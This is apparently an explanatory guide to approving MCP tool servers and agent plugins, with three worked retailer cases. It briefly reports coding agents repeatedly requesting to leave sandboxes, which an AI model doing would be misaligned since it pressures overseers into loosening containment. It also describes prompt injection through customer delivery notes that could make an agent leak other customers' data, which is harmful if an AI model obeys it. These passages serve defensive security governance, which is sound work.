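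The NSA helped write the joint guidance, but its own advice on MCP assumes that some agents will handle private data. It recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data and using local servers for anything private. Local servers have their own risks, so the agency's advice to use maintained projects, the organisation's strictest code audit and sandboxes also matters.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a more general AI Risk Management Framework. According to Errico and colleagues, it doesn't specifically address agents that choose tools as they work. OWASP links its own framework to NIST's, which may help organisations that already use the NIST framework. In February 2026, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative.

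The Model Context Protocol project's guidance is mostly for people who build servers and agent programs. For example, it requires a proxy's consent page to name the program requesting access and list the permissions requested. A reviewer can use these rules to find badly built servers, but not to decide whether an organisation should use a well-built one. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* explains that the protocol can't enforce consent or tool safety itself.

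The agencies and OWASP agree on most of the basics: tools should have as little access as possible, people should approve high-impact actions, and organisations should keep logs. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) also recommends least access and human oversight.

A local server that accepts web connections can follow one OWASP document and still be rejected under another. According to Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide*, OWASP tells developers to accept connections only from the same computer and check which website sent each request. OWASP's governance framework calls for rejecting a local server that relies on the same-computer restriction instead of authenticating the caller. A reviewer should therefore ask for authentication as well as these two measures.

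### Which recommendations rest on measurement

The advice to check tools again after approval is well supported, because listings in Kraishan's census often changed. Experiments also support isolating servers, although isolation can't stop a server from misusing the access it needs.

Some evidence supports judging tools in combination. According to Cycode's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 measured a 78.3% attack success rate when one agent had five tool servers. That figure alone doesn't show how much each extra server adds to the risk. The gateway tests described earlier are more useful because attacks succeeded less often when the model received fewer tool descriptions.

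The evidence for human approval doesn't justify its prominence in the guidance. In Anthropic's test, human reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands. The agencies sensibly say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. But an approval prompt shouldn't be the main reason for accepting a tool that could do serious damage.

OWASP's tiers and scores appear to rest on professional judgement. They can help reviewers treat similar requests alike, but a score of 24 doesn't mean a server is twice as likely to cause harm as one with a score of 12.

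### How strict the list should be

The six agencies favour a short list of approved tools. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Tenable goes further and recommends turning off MCP in VS Code.

A short list is also easier to review properly. Ten tools form 45 pairs, while 40 tools form 780. Nobody is likely to check 780 pairs for possible leaks, and checking pairs could still miss leaks that involve three tools, as in the garden party example.

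Pomerium warns that an approval process fails if people can install an unofficial tool faster than they can get an official one. Pomerium sells software that controls access to tool servers, so it benefits when companies allow more servers under supervision. But Microsoft takes a similar view of its own staff's use of MCP. It relies on trusted servers and an up-to-date catalogue, and describes its goal as "practical governance that lets builders move fast while keeping our data safe".

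Refusing a server may leave an organisation with a more dangerous one if someone responds by setting up their own without approval. OWASP's list of the ten main MCP risks, still in beta, includes these "shadow" servers. Developers and researchers often set them up for testing or convenience, frequently with default passwords.

How often that happens is unclear. Clutch Security's estimate of unofficial servers doesn't show why people installed them. The closest evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues' review of coding agents, in which repeated requests to leave a sandbox led some users to turn the sandbox off. It's reasonable to expect that a slow approval process would likewise lead some people to bypass it.

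How much work an organisation loses by restricting tools is just as uncertain. Errico and colleagues cite organisations that report saving 50–70% of the time spent on routine tasks after adopting MCP. Even if those figures are accurate, a short list of approved tools that includes the ones people use most might keep most of the benefit.

A broad list is also risky, because logging a tool's activity doesn't prevent it from stealing data. A very short list makes sense where the data is highly sensitive and the organisation can also block unapproved agent programs. Elsewhere, it is better to limit access strictly and answer low-risk requests quickly. For example, the organisation could give a same-day answer on a server that only reads public information, but wait for the data's owner to decide on one that can change customer records.

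An organisation introducing its first approved list also needs to deal with tools already in use. OWASP's 90-day plan, as Pomerium describes it, starts with an inventory and an amnesty during which staff can report their own servers. This shows reviewers what staff need before they start refusing requests.

### A read-only documentation server

Suppose a retailer receives three requests to approve tools. In the first, developers want a remote server that searches a programming library's public documentation. The library's maker publishes and runs the server, and it doesn't require sign-in.

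**Decision:** approve it for all developers. The server can't change anything, and the worst direct leak is whatever the agent puts in a search. It can still return hostile text to a coding agent that can run commands, so the approval has four conditions:

- The allowlist contains the server's exact address.
- The agent can use only the search and reading tools, and any new tool stays blocked.
- Developers keep customer data and access keys out of these sessions.
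- The agent runs in a sandbox with limited outgoing connections.

The reviewer should test the tools rather than rely on a "read-only" label. Copying the documentation to an internal site would remove the reliance on an outside operator, but somebody would have to keep the copy current, which is probably not worthwhile for public information.

### A local database server with write access

In the second request, a sales analyst wants a local server from an independent developer that can search customer records and correct mistakes in them. The analyst plans to put the production database password in the server's configuration.

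The organisation should refuse the request but approve read-only access to a copy of the database. The password alone would rule out the original request under OWASP's framework. The analyst also spends most of the time searching, so the agent doesn't need permission to change records.

The database itself should enforce the read-only limit, because hiding the server's "update" and "delete" tools from the model wouldn't restrain malicious server code. The other conditions are:

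- The copy leaves out payment details and other fields the analyst doesn't need.
- The server gets a short-lived credential that works only on the copy.
- Someone audits the code, and the organisation pins the reviewed package and its libraries.
- The server runs in a sandbox that can connect only to the database copy.
- The agent has no email or web tools in the same session.

The last condition matters because customers can write some of the text in their records, such as delivery notes. An instruction hidden in one of these notes could lead the agent to send other customers' details to an attacker.

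The agent can still save a list of suggested corrections for the analyst to check and enter through the company's normal sales program. This is slower than direct write access, but the program can apply its usual checks and record who made each change.

### A community plugin with hooks

In the third request, a developer wants a plugin from a community marketplace to tidy code and run tests. The plugin contains two skills, a local tool server and three command hooks. One hook tidies the code, another runs the tests, and the third sends usage data to the plugin's author.

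OWASP's tiers don't fit this request well. They classify a server by its riskiest tool, but a hook isn't a tool and can run without the model calling it. A plugin with a harmless server could still contain a dangerous hook.

The company refuses the published plugin and approves a smaller copy in its own marketplace. The copy keeps the skills and the hook that tidies code. It leaves out the usage-data hook and the tool server because the developer doesn't need them. Developers can run tests themselves, since tests execute code from the project, which may come from a stranger.

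Before publishing the copy, a reviewer reads every skill and script and confirms that none downloads code or instructions. The licence must also allow the company to modify the plugin. The administrator then pins the approved commit and enables the hook through managed settings.

If nobody is willing to maintain the copy, the company should refuse the plugin. A short tidying script written in-house would meet most of the need.

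### Owners and new reviews

Each approved tool needs an owner who can answer questions about it and has the authority to withdraw it.

| Approved tool | Owner | Events that trigger a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation server | Head of developer tools | New or changed tools, a new address or operator, a sign-in requirement, or a request to use it with private data |
| Read-only database server | Head of sales data, with a named engineer responsible for the package | A new version, a newly found flaw, extra data fields, a request for write access, or another tool in the same session |
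| Modified plugin | Named engineer on the developer tools team | Any change to a skill or hook, a security fix in the original, a change in how the agent runs hooks, or the engineer's departure |

Changes in use matter as much as changes in code. The NSA warns that someone may deploy a simple weather server without restrictions and later repurpose it for sensitive data.

Approvals also need an end date, because the organisation won't notice every change. The joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate describes a fictional purchasing agent whose permissions nobody reviewed after it entered service. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The retailer could renew its approval of the documentation server once a year and of the database server every three months. If an owner doesn't renew an approval on time, the administrator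 removes the tool from the allowlist and cancels its credentials.
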